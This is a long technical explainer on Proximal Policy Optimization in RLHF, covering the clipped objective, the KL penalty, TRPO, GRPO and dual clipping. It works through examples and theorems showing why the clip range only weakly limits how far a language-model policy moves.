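# PPO's clipped objective in RLHF: what the clip range limits and why policies still move far

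## How PPO trains a language model on human preferences

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a system's behaviour over repeated trials so that it collects more reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn GPT-3, which continues whatever text it receives, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The overall method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and PPO was the first algorithm used to apply it to language models at scale.

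PPO is best known for its clipped objective. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or a piece of a word), and PPO raises the probability of tokens that turned out well. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, changing it further in the same direction no longer improves the clipped objective. This only weakly limits how far training can move the model overall, partly because the 20 per cent is measured from a copy of the model that is only one round of training old.

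### The loop

PPO requires a reasonable starting model and a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues made the starting model by fine-tuning GPT-3 on labelers' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and training pushed the preferred response's score above the other's in every pair. The gap between two scores gives the log odds that a person would prefer the first response, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a preference for it about 73 per cent of the time.

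Then the loop begins. One round of it, an iteration, goes like this:

1. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts. The software stores the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The trainer subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting model. For each token the penalty is β × log(p / p₀), where p is the token's probability under the model that wrote it and p₀ its probability under the starting model.
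4. A further network, the critic, predicts future reward at each point in the text. From these predictions and the actual rewards the trainer estimates each token's advantage: how much better the token was than what the model would do on average at that point.
5. The trainer splits the batch into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
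6. The trainer discards the responses, and the updated model writes new ones.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues sampled 512 responses per iteration, split them into eight minibatches of 64, and made one pass, or epoch, over the batch. PPO in its original form makes several. InstructGPT's PPO training used 256,000 responses in total, or about 500 iterations and 4,000 gradient steps.

They set β to 0.02. If the model becomes twice as likely to write a token as it was originally, the penalty for that token lowers the reward by 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014 points. Over a hundred such tokens, the penalty adds up to about 1.4 points, which is more than the one-point gap at which the reward model gives the higher-scoring of two responses a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, give two reasons for the penalty.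 It keeps the model from settling too early on one way of answering, and it keeps the responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, beyond which a high score may mean very little.

### Tokens as actions

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. Zheng and colleagues treat the dialogue so far as the state and the next token as the action. Appending that token gives the next state. A response of 300 tokens is therefore 300 actions, and PPO calculates an advantage and applies its clip separately for each one.

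Ouyang and colleagues describe the same set-up as a "bandit environment", the term for a task with a single decision. The model responds to a prompt and receives a reward, and the episode ends. Both descriptions are right, because the reward model scores the response as a whole while the optimiser works token by token. The single score therefore has to be spread over the tokens.

PPO uses a critic, which predicts the final reward from each point in the response, to estimate how much each token helped. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, the token's estimated advantage is 0.3, minus any penalty on that token. This estimate depends heavily on the critic being right. Subtracting the first prediction from the actual reward instead relies less on the critic, but the result is noisier because it also reflects everything that happened later in the response. Practitioners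 usually blend the two estimates with generalized advantage estimation, in which a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture. At λ = 0 only the difference between successive predictions is used, and at λ = 1 only the estimate based on the actual reward.

### Three policies, two comparisons

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, so a language model is already a policy. Three policies matter in RLHF.

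The current policy is the model being trained, and it changes with every gradient step. The sampling policy is the version that generated the current batch of responses, which Schulman and colleagues call the "old" policy. The reference model is the frozen model that RLHF started from. The current and sampling policies are identical at the start of each iteration. The current policy then moves away from the sampling policy over the minibatch steps, and becomes the new sampling policy at the next round of sampling. The sampling policy doesn't have to be kept in memory as a separate model, because the probabilities stored in step 1 are enough.

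The clip compares the current policy with the sampling policy, while the penalty in step 3 compares the sampling policy with the reference model. In a run like InstructGPT's, the sampling policy is updated about 500 times, but the reference model stays fixed. A token whose probability grows by a tenth in each of 50 iterations stays well within a 20 per cent clip range every time, yet it ends up about 117 times as likely as at the start, for example rising from 0.5 to 59 per cent. Only the reference penalty takes this cumulative change into account, and it discourages the change without forbidding it.

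### The surrogate objective

Limiting the distance from the sampling policy is meant to make it safer to take several gradient steps on each batch of samples. The plain policy gradient method, which PPO builds on, takes one step per batch and then discards the batch. Generating samples takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to take more steps on each batch. But according to Schulman and colleagues, doing this with the plain objective has no good justification, and in practice it often leads to "destructively large policy updates". After the first step, the policy being updated is no longer the one that produced the samples.

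Part of the problem has a standard remedy. Let the probability ratio of a token be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. The unclipped surrogate objective is then

surrogate = average over sampled tokens of (ratio × advantage).

If the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current policy gives it 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. The token is weighted by 1.5 because the current policy would generate it 1.5 times as often in the same context.

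The ratio corrects for the change in a token's probability, but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. Suppose training has made the model more likely to open with a numbered list. The batch still consists of texts that the sampling policy wrote, mostly in ordinary paragraphs, and the surrogate objective still weights each position by how often the sampling policy reached it.

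Measuring a new policy on the old policy's states goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They considered a new policy that follows a candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. If the candidate's actions look better on average in the states that the old policy reaches, a small enough α is certain to improve the true reward. They warned that "significant degradation could occur" with a full switch to the candidate (α = 1). The surrogate and the true reward have the same value and slope at the sampling policy, so a tiny step that improves one improves the other. But the slope doesn't determine how large a step can be before the two diverge.

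*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact expression for the error of the surrogate objective in language models. Each token contributes an error proportional to (its ratio − 1) × (1 − the product of the ratios of all later tokens). If the two policies differ at only one position in the response, the error is zero. Errors arise when changes at several positions compound, which happens quickly over a long response. If 200 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, the response as a whole becomes about 7.3 times as likely, though no single token's probability has changed by more than one per cent.

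### Measuring the distance between two policies

To keep the current policy near the sampling policy one needs a measure of "near". Two are in common use, and both compare the full lists of probabilities that two policies give to the possible next tokens. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens:

| Token | Sampling policy | Current policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
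| maybe | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is ½ × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20. This means a fifth of the probability has moved from some tokens to others. Total variation is 0 for identical policies and never exceeds 1.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of two policies' probabilities, weighted by the first policy. From the sampling policy to the current one, it is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.50) + 0.20 × log(0.20/0.30) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.20), or about 0.085. In the opposite direction it is 0.092, so the order matters, but not much for small changes. Unlike total variation, KL divergence has no upper limit. If the current policy instead matched the sampling policy except that it moved the 0.10 probability of "maybe" equally to the other two tokens, total variation would be 0.10, but the KL divergence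 from the sampling policy would be infinite. Averaged over the responses that the model writes, the penalty in step 3 of the loop is β times the KL divergence from that model to the reference model.

Pinsker's inequality bounds the square of total variation by half the KL divergence (0.040 against 0.043 in the example), so limiting KL divergence also limits total variation. Total variation also equals half the average of |ratio − 1| over tokens drawn from the sampling policy, as Qi and colleagues point out. With the ratios in the table, ½ × (0.70 × 0.29 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 1.00) again gives 0.20. The ratio of one sampled token therefore gives a very rough estimate of the distance between the two policies at that point.

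### TRPO, and why PPO gave up its constraint

A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the sampling policy for the surrogate to be a reliable guide. PPO's direct predecessor draws the border of that region explicitly. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, began with a guarantee, which in words runs

true reward of the new policy ≥ surrogate − C × (largest KL divergence in any state).

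The surrogate here includes the old policy's reward, so the two sides are equal when the policy doesn't change. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side therefore also raises the true reward, and an algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every iteration never makes the policy worse, provided the advantages are exact.

The guarantee is impractical because C is so large. In Schulman and colleagues' version, C is 4Mγ/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest possible advantage and γ, the discount factor, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, C is about 40,000. A KL divergence of just 0.01 in the worst state would then lower the guaranteed reward by about 400, while the surrogate could raise it by at most 100 under the same assumptions. An algorithm that followed the guarantee strictly would therefore hardly change the policy.

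TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit, maximising the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence from the sampling policy at or below δ. It limits the average KL divergence over the visited states instead of the largest, since checking every state is impractical. These compromises are sensible, but they lose the strict guarantee. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, TRPO approximates the surrogate as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic around the current parameters. It then computes the best step under that approximation with the conjugate gradient method, which avoids storing the enormous matrix that defines the quadratic. Finally, a line search shortens the step until the policy satisfies the actual KL limit.

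Schulman and colleagues considered TRPO reliable, but relatively complicated and unsuited to networks that contain noise such as dropout or share parameters between the policy and the critic. They wanted a first-order method, which needs only ordinary gradients and runs on standard neural-network optimisers. Their experiments showed that subtracting a fixed multiple of the KL divergence from the surrogate was not enough, because no single multiple suits different problems, or even the whole of one training run. Their main answer was the clipped objective, which has no δ or line search and does not calculate the KL divergence between the two policies. For this reason, *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) denies that it defines a trust region in the formal sense.

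### GRPO and answers that a program can check

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from verifiable-reward training, a related method that uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. The outcome of the check replaces the reward model's score. The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has no critic. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight responses are correct, every token in the correct responses gets an advantage of 0.75 and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.25, even tokens in steps that were good. Some versions also rescale the advantages.

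Qi and colleagues count GRPO as a variant of PPO because it keeps the ratio and the clip unchanged. The theory behind the ratio and clip also carries over to verifiable rewards. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the TRPO guarantee for that setting and adds that it holds with the KL divergence taken in either direction. Findings about what the clip does to a token's probability should therefore apply to preference RLHF too, though the size of the effects may differ. Findings about advantages transfer less well, since a critic can be wrong in ways that a group average cannot. The difference in reward matters most when the policy moves far from the reference model. A program that compares a final number with the right one stays accurate however far the policy moves, but a reward model is trained on responses written near the starting point, so it may give high scores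 to a distant policy for text that no labeler would have preferred.

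## What the clipped objective does to a single token

In the unclipped surrogate objective, each sampled token contributes its ratio r times its advantage A. PPO replaces that product with

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

The clip function returns the ratio r when it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer end of that range. At ε = 0.2, the value Schulman and colleagues suggested, a ratio of 0.5 becomes 0.8, a ratio of 1.1 stays 1.1, and a ratio of 3 becomes 1.2. Training raises the average over the sampled tokens, as it does with the unclipped surrogate.

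### The cases

The clipped objective's effect on a token depends on the sign of the token's advantage and on whether its probability ratio is below, inside or above the clip range. The table uses advantages of +1 and −1.

| Advantage | Ratio | r·A | clip(r)·A | Value (the smaller) | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
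| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The gradient factor is the derivative of the value with respect to the token's log probability. A positive factor raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Where the value is r·A, the factor is also r·A, because the derivative of r with respect to log r is r. Where the value is a constant such as 1.2, the factor is zero. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) derives the same cases for a GRPO variant that computes one ratio per response.

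A token with advantage +1 and ratio 1.5 turned out better than expected, and earlier steps have already made it 50 per cent more likely than it was under the sampling policy. Making it more likely still would leave its term in the objective at 1.2, so the token no longer affects the update. A token with advantage −1 and ratio 0.5 also has no effect. It turned out worse than expected, its probability has already halved, and a further fall would leave its term at −0.8.

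*The Clipping Function in PPO* (Liu, 2026) proves that the formula is equivalent to the simpler min(r·A, A + ε|A|). At r = 1, each token's value is A, and changing the token's probability can add at most ε|A|, which is a fifth of the advantage's size when ε = 0.2. The objective therefore has an upper limit for each token but no lower limit.

### The clip as a mask

Qi and colleagues write the clip as a mask, a factor of 0 or 1 that multiplies r·A and gives the same gradients as the original formula. The mask is 0 if the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1 + ε, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1 − ε. Otherwise it is 1. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) states the same condition in terms of r·A. The gradient vanishes only if the ratio has left the range and r·A is at least as high as it was at the start of the iteration, so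 the ratio must have left the range in the direction that increases r·A.

The mask does nothing at the first gradient step of an iteration because every ratio is still 1. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping can therefore be switched on without taking effect. A run that takes only one step per batch uses the plain policy gradient throughout, as long as the software computes the probabilities in the ratio's numerator and denominator the same way. InstructGPT's training took eight steps per batch but used each response only once, so any masking of a response's tokens came from ratio changes caused by earlier steps on other responses.

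A zero gradient factor also can't bring a ratio back. For a token with positive advantage, the objective has the same value at every ratio from 1.2 upwards, and Liu concludes that the clip alone doesn't prevent the ratio from drifting arbitrarily far. All tokens share the same weights, so a step that raises one token's probability changes many others. Wang and colleagues prove that such steps can move a ratio further outside the clip range even when its own gradient is already zero.

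A token can leave the clip range and still have an active gradient, which matters when reading training logs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes code for PPO in RLHF that reports a clip fraction, the share of tokens with |r − 1| > ε. This figure overstates how much the clip removes because it counts tokens outside the range whose gradient is still active. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, sorted the tokens outside the range in a GRPO run by the sign of the advantage and the side of the range. Leaving out tokens with zero advantage, 55 per cent fell in the two categories where the clip does nothing, so a clip fraction counted from |r − 1| would have been more than twice the share of tokens that the clip had masked.

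Before clipping, the same code subtracts the batch mean from the advantages and divides by the standard deviation. With the plain surrogate, subtracting a constant from every advantage doesn't change the expected gradient at the start of an iteration. With the clip, it can change the result, because the sign of the advantage determines which end of the range applies. A token with an advantage of 0.1 in a batch that averages 0.3 gets a negative advantage, so its gradient becomes zero when the ratio falls below 0.8 instead of when it rises above 1.2. Liu shows that adding a constant to the advantage generally changes the policy that maximises the clipped objective.

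### What the minimum adds

Schulman and colleagues take the minimum of r·A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, rather than using the clipped term alone, so that the objective is a pessimistic estimate that never exceeds the unclipped surrogate, r·A. When the ratio moves outside the clip range, the objective stops increasing if the move improves the surrogate, but keeps decreasing if the move makes the surrogate worse.

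The min also preserves the gradient when a ratio has moved the wrong way. Suppose a token has an advantage of +1, but steps on other tokens have lowered its ratio to 0.7. Without the min, its value is 0.8, a constant, so there is no gradient to raise its probability. With the min, its value and gradient factor are both 0.7, which pushes the probability back up. The factor shrinks with the ratio, so the push is weaker than it was at the start, but it never reaches zero.

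The active gradients can also pull back a ratio that has risen too far. Suppose a common opening word appears in many responses to the same prompt, half the time with an advantage of +1 and half the time with −0.5. Inside the clip range, the average update raises the ratio. Above 1.2, the samples with positive advantage lose their gradient while those with negative advantage keep theirs, so the average update lowers the ratio and it settles near 1.2. Without the min, both groups would lose their gradient above 1.2 and nothing would pull the ratio back. Liu proves more generally that if a token's advantage takes both signs, the ratio that maximises its expected clipped value lies inside the range.

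Wang and colleagues tested the version without the min on simulated robots. It failed on every task, and they describe its performance as "extremely bad". A second version without the min, which used the KL divergence instead of the ratio to decide when to clip, also failed on every task. They also found that far fewer samples had moved out of range in the wrong direction when the min was present.

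Liu and Chen, however, got good results in language models without the min. They trained two small open-weight Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Their method allows four separate bounds, but they set all four to 0.2, which makes the objective the same plain clip that failed for Wang and colleagues. On three sets of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 38.3 per cent correct over 64 attempts per problem, compared with 34.5 per cent with standard GRPO. It solved 70.3 per cent of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 59.4 per cent with GRPO.

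These results come from one random seed, but they are hard to reconcile with the min always being essential. The min probably mattered less in Liu and Chen's training because far fewer ratios left the range. Only 0.215 per cent of their tokens had a ratio above 1.2, whereas on three of Wang and colleagues' tasks more than 30 per cent of ratios ended up outside the range, so many more samples could get stuck. Liu and Chen's ablation also gives the min some support. When they removed the gradient only from tokens with positive advantage and a low ratio, which need it to recover, average accuracy fell to 32.6 per cent, below standard GRPO. The gain came mostly from limiting tokens with negative advantage and a high ratio.

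### The open side and the dual clip

The min leaves the objective unclipped when a token's advantage is negative and its ratio is above the clip range. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio is 1.5, both the objective's value and the gradient factor are −1.5. At a ratio of 50 they are −50, and PPO's objective sets no limit on them. With a positive advantage, the gradient factor can't exceed 1.2 times the advantage, so a single token with a negative advantage and a very high ratio can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones.

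A token that turned out badly can have a large ratio only if the model has become much more likely to write it. This can happen when the same token turns out well in other responses. It happens more easily when the samples come from a much older version of the model, because a token whose probability has since risen from 0.001 to 0.05 starts with a ratio of 50. In Liu and Chen's runs, the average ratio was 1.0002, but the largest was about 40.

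Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem while training a system to play one-against-one matches in the video game Honor of Kings. Their samples came from many versions of the policy, some of them very different from the current one. Their remedy, the dual clip, adds a floor for negative advantages:

max( min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ), c·A ), with c greater than 1.

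With c = 3, the value used in the dual-clip paper, a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5 has a value of −3 instead of −5. Because −3 is a constant, its gradient factor is zero. The dual clip therefore removes the downward push on such a token once the ratio passes 3, rather than just capping it, so the sample provides no correction even though the token's probability has more than tripled despite a negative advantage.

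The game-playing system won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but this is weak evidence for the dual clip because Ye and colleagues ran ablations on other parts of the system and not on this one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained on computers spread around the world, provides more direct evidence. Spikes in the loss and the gradient led to the model's collapse, especially at larger sizes, and the developers traced a major part of the problem to the open side. They added an upper bound on the ratio for negative advantages, which has the same effect as c. The bound is meant to exclude ratios of a hundred or more, and they recommend setting it far enough above 1 + ε to allow large moves away from bad responses. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses the dual clip for the same reason when training agents that operate web pages.

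It is less clear whether the dual clip improves a run that isn't collapsing. In Liu and Chen's comparison, a dual clip with c = 3 left average accuracy at 34.5 per cent, the same as standard GRPO, while a limit at 1.2 on the same side raised it to 37.7 per cent. These figures suggest that the limit's exact value matters, although Liu and Chen argue that it only needs to be finite. The gain seems to have come mainly from tokens with ratios between 1.2 and 3 rather than from the rare extreme ones.

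### The clip range in probabilities

The clip range is the same for every token when expressed as a ratio, but not when expressed as a change in probability. Multiplying the bounds by the token's probability under the sampling policy gives the points at which its gradient stops:

| Old probability | Lower stop (A < 0) | Upper stop (A > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 |
| 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.096 |
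| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | none |

At ε = 0.2, a token with positive advantage and a starting probability of 0.001 can gain only 0.0002 before its gradient stops, while one starting at 0.5 can gain 0.1, or 500 times as much. For a token starting at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1. *DCPO* (2025) notes that the threshold is 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.833 here. A token with positive advantage that starts above this threshold keeps its gradient however far its probability rises.

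No single value of ε suits both unlikely and likely tokens. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with probability 0.08. With ε = 0.2, the upper bound allows it to rise by only 0.016, although there is room for a rise of 0.92. Allowing a rise of 0.4 would require ε = 5. The bound would then no longer limit a token with probability 0.8, since it would allow a rise of 4.0 when only 0.2 is possible.

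Because the clip range resets every iteration, a token with probability 0.001 that always gained the full 20 per cent would reach 0.49 after 34 iterations. But the token would need a positive advantage each time, and the model has to sample it first, which at a probability of 0.001 happens about once in every thousand visits to the same context. Wang and colleagues warn that the best action may keep losing probability if its initial probability is very low. They argue that a limit on KL divergence doesn't have this bias because it averages over all actions.

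Qi and colleagues compare two changes to show that the ratio is a poor measure of how much probability moves. In one, a token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so with a positive advantage its gradient would have stopped at 0.00012. In the other, a token falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.808, just inside the range, so its gradient stays active. Yet the fall moves 0.19 of the probability, and the rise only 0.0099. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence from the sampling policy is about 0.18 for the fall and 0.0095 for the rise. By both measures, the change the clip allows is about 19 times as large as the one it would have stopped.

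This happens because half of |r − 1| equals the total variation only on average over many sampled tokens. For the rare token, half of |r − 1| is 49.5, far above the true total variation of 0.0099. For the common token it is 0.096, about half of the true 0.19. The rest comes from the other tokens, whose combined probability has grown from 0.01 to 0.20. PPO computes ratios only for the tokens the model wrote, and in that context 99 out of 100 samples were the common token. Some researchers have responded by raising the upper bound, while others, including Qi and colleagues, have replaced the ratio test with an estimate of how much probability has moved.

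### The complete loss

The clipped term is one of three in the objective that Schulman and colleagues give for PPO. For each token, training maximises the average of

clipped term − c₁ × (V − V_target)² + c₂ × entropy.

V is the critic's prediction, and V_target is the value that the trainer calculates from the rewards that followed. The squared difference between them is the loss that trains the critic. Entropy is −Σ p log p over every possible next token, and is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. It is 0.80 for probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and 1.03 for 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The entropy bonus encourages exploration, and its weight, c₂, is usually small. At c₂ = 0.01, which Wang and colleagues used for Atari games, the bonus is only 0.0023 larger for the more even of these two distributions.

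Not every implementation uses all three terms. Schulman and colleagues needed the combined form for networks that share weights between the policy and the critic. When they compared objectives on simulated robots, they kept the two networks separate and left out the entropy bonus. The RLHF code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds half the squared value error with a weight of 0.1 and has no entropy term.

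The clip doesn't affect the value term or the entropy bonus, because neither contains the ratio. If every token in a minibatch had moved past the clip range in the direction its advantage favors, the clipped term would contribute no gradient, but the other two terms would still change the weights. The value term changes the policy only if the critic shares weights with it. The entropy bonus acts on the policy directly, over the whole vocabulary at every position. For example, if the probability of a token with a negative advantage has fallen from 0.90 to 0.70, its ratio is 0.78 and the clip has removed its gradient, but the entropy bonus still pushes its probability down.

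The penalty for departing from the reference model can be inside or outside the clipped term. InstructGPT includes it in the reward, and therefore in the advantage, so when the clip removes a token's gradient, that token's penalty has no effect on that step either. The form of GRPO that Li and colleagues describe subtracts the penalty outside the min, so it still pulls the policy towards the reference model even where the clip has removed the gradient from the clipped term.

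## What can be proved about clipping

The clipped objective can't guarantee that the current policy stays close to the sampling policy. Keeping every probability ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 would do so, but clipping takes effect only after a ratio has left that range, and at each position it applies to only one token out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In the proofs that PPO converges, small steps or a separate limit on KL divergence keep the two policies close.

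### Overshooting the range

The clip has no effect on the first gradient step of an iteration, so it can't limit how far that step moves the policy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that the length of this step depends on how steep the surrogate is and on the optimiser. They conclude that the policy can end up arbitrarily far outside the trust region.

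Suppose a policy chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Its only trainable parameters are three logits, which the softmax function exponentiates and rescales to give probabilities. The policy samples the first token, whose advantage is 1. The gradient on the first logit is 1 minus the first token's probability, and the gradient on each other logit is the negative of its own token's probability, which gives (0.9, −0.3, −0.6). A step of size 0.1 therefore adds 0.09 to the first logit and subtracts 0.03 and 0.06 from the others.

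| Step size | New probability of the sampled token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.113 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.128 | 1.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.308 | 3.08 |

These ratios don't depend on ε. With a clip range of 0.99 to 1.01, a step of size 1.0 would still triple the token's probability. The clip then removes the token's gradient but doesn't pull the ratio back.

Smaller steps reduce the overshoot but don't remove it. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the ratio to 1.13, where the gradient is still active. The second raises it to 1.30, where the gradient stops. Learning rates for language models are tiny, often around 10⁻⁶ according to Qi and colleagues, but each step changes a very large number of weights at once, so you can't tell from the learning rate alone how far a ratio will move.

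### How other tokens push a clipped ratio further

A ratio can also leave the clip range when the steps are too small to overshoot it. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" 20 per cent of the time on prompt X and 60 per cent of the time on prompt Y. The word has an advantage of 1 on both prompts, and the only trainable weight adds the same amount to both log odds. Training raises this weight until the probability on X reaches 24 per cent, where its ratio is 1.2 and its gradient stops. The probability on Y is then about 65 per cent, a ratio of 1.09, so the gradient from Y keeps raising the weight until the probability on Y reaches 72 per cent. By then the probability on X has risen to 30 per cent, a ratio of 1.5.

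If Y had started at 90 per cent, its probability could never have reached 1.2 times that. Its gradient would have weakened as the probability approached 100 per cent, but the clip would never have stopped the gradient from pushing X's ratio up.

Wang and colleagues give the general condition in a theorem. Let L be the clipped objective averaged over the batch, and let r and A be the ratio and advantage of a token that the clip has already masked. If

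(∇L · ∇r) × A > 0,

then any sufficiently small gradient step moves r further from 1. The dot product is the rate at which r changes as the weights move along the gradient of L. If A is positive and r is above the range, a positive rate raises r further. If A is negative and r is below the range, a negative rate lowers it further. The masked token contributes nothing to ∇L, so the push comes entirely from other tokens. In words, the condition is that the other tokens' combined update moves the masked token's probability in the direction that its own advantage favored.

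Wang and colleagues checked this condition on a million samples from simulated control tasks and found that it held for 25 to 45 per cent of them, depending on the task. The theorem covers only the direction of a small step, so it doesn't determine how far the ratio will drift. By the same reasoning, when the product is negative, the other tokens bring the ratio back towards the range.

Wang and colleagues also mention momentum as a cause. An optimiser with momentum moves along a running average of past gradients. With a typical decay factor of 0.9, when a token's gradient drops to zero, its contribution to that average is still 90 per cent of its previous size at the next step and 81 per cent at the one after. A token can therefore keep moving outwards for several steps after the clip has masked it, even without gradients from other tokens.

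To counter the drift, Wang and colleagues propose a "rollback", which replaces the flat part of the objective with a slope back towards the range. For a positive advantage and a ratio above 1 + ε, the value becomes

A × ( −α·r + (1 + α)(1 + ε) ).

With α = 0.3, ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1, a token with a ratio of 1.5 has a value of 1.11 instead of 1.2. Its gradient factor is −0.45 instead of zero, so its probability falls. Wang and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, the policy that maximises the new objective has every ratio inside the range. But a few gradient steps may not get close to that maximum, and the first step is still the same as it would be without clipping.

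### Unlimited KL divergence at a ratio of 1

Even a sampled token whose ratio stays in range reveals little about the rest of the distribution. Suppose the sampling policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the current policy gives them 0.5, 0.000001 and 0.499999. If the model sampled the first token, its ratio is exactly 1. The KL divergence from the sampling policy to the current one is

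0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.000001) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.499999) ≈ 3.11 − 0.17 = 2.93 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Total variation is 0.25, because a quarter of the probability has moved from the second token to the third. Each further tenfold reduction in the second token's probability adds about 0.58 nats, while total variation stays at about 0.25.

Wang and colleagues prove this in general in a second theorem. With at least three possible actions, the KL divergence can be infinite while the sampled action's ratio stays inside the clip range. This happens when all of one unsampled action's probability moves to another unsampled action. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so for a language model the divergence can be arbitrarily large but not infinite. The theorem also covers continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, as in robot control.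 If the distribution narrows while its mean moves away from the sampled action, the density at that action can stay the same even as the KL divergence grows without limit.

The theorem establishes what the clip range permits, but training may not reach such extremes. In the softmax example above, raising the sampled token's logit lowers the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so two unsampled tokens with equal probabilities would remain equal. For only one of them to collapse, the change would have to come from other contexts through the shared weights. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

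### A bound that holds if every ratio is in range

The original TRPO guarantee depends on total variation. Schulman and colleagues first proved it with a penalty of C times the square of the largest total variation in any state, then replaced the square with KL divergence, which is at least as large. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) use this to reply to Wang and colleagues that an unbounded KL divergence doesn't rule out a trust region, because total variation may still be small. In the example above, the squared total variation is 0.0625, about 1/47 of the KL divergence.

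Sun and colleagues prove that if every ratio lies between M₁ and M₂, in every state and for every action, then

largest total variation ≤ min( 1/M₁ − 1, M₂ − 1 ).

The second part holds because total variation equals the total probability gained by the actions that became more likely, each of these actions gains at most M₂ − 1 times its old probability, and their old probabilities add up to at most 1. For ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, the bound is min(0.25, 0.20) = 0.20.

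The condition also rules out Wang and colleagues' construction. KL divergence from the sampling policy is the average of −ln r, so if no ratio is below 0.8, the divergence can't exceed −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 nats. The two results are consistent because Sun and colleagues assume a bound on every action's ratio, while Wang and colleagues assume one only on the sampled action's. In the three-token example, the other two ratios are 0.000004 and 2.0, so the condition fails.

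PPO doesn't meet the condition in practice. It calculates ratios only for the tokens that the model wrote, and even these can leave the clip range because updates overshoot and tokens share weights. Sun and colleagues found ratios outside the range with both constant and decaying learning rates. On one simulated robot, the ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5 with ε = 0.1. For these values the formula gives a bound of 3.5 on total variation, which has no effect because total variation can't exceed 1.

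### The clip as a one-sample estimate

Qi and colleagues use the equality between total variation and half the average of |r − 1| to explain what the clip measures. To derive it, let p be a token's probability under the sampling policy and q its probability under the current policy. Multiplying and dividing each term by p gives

total variation = ½ Σ |q − p| = ½ Σ p × |q/p − 1| = ½ × average of |r − 1|,

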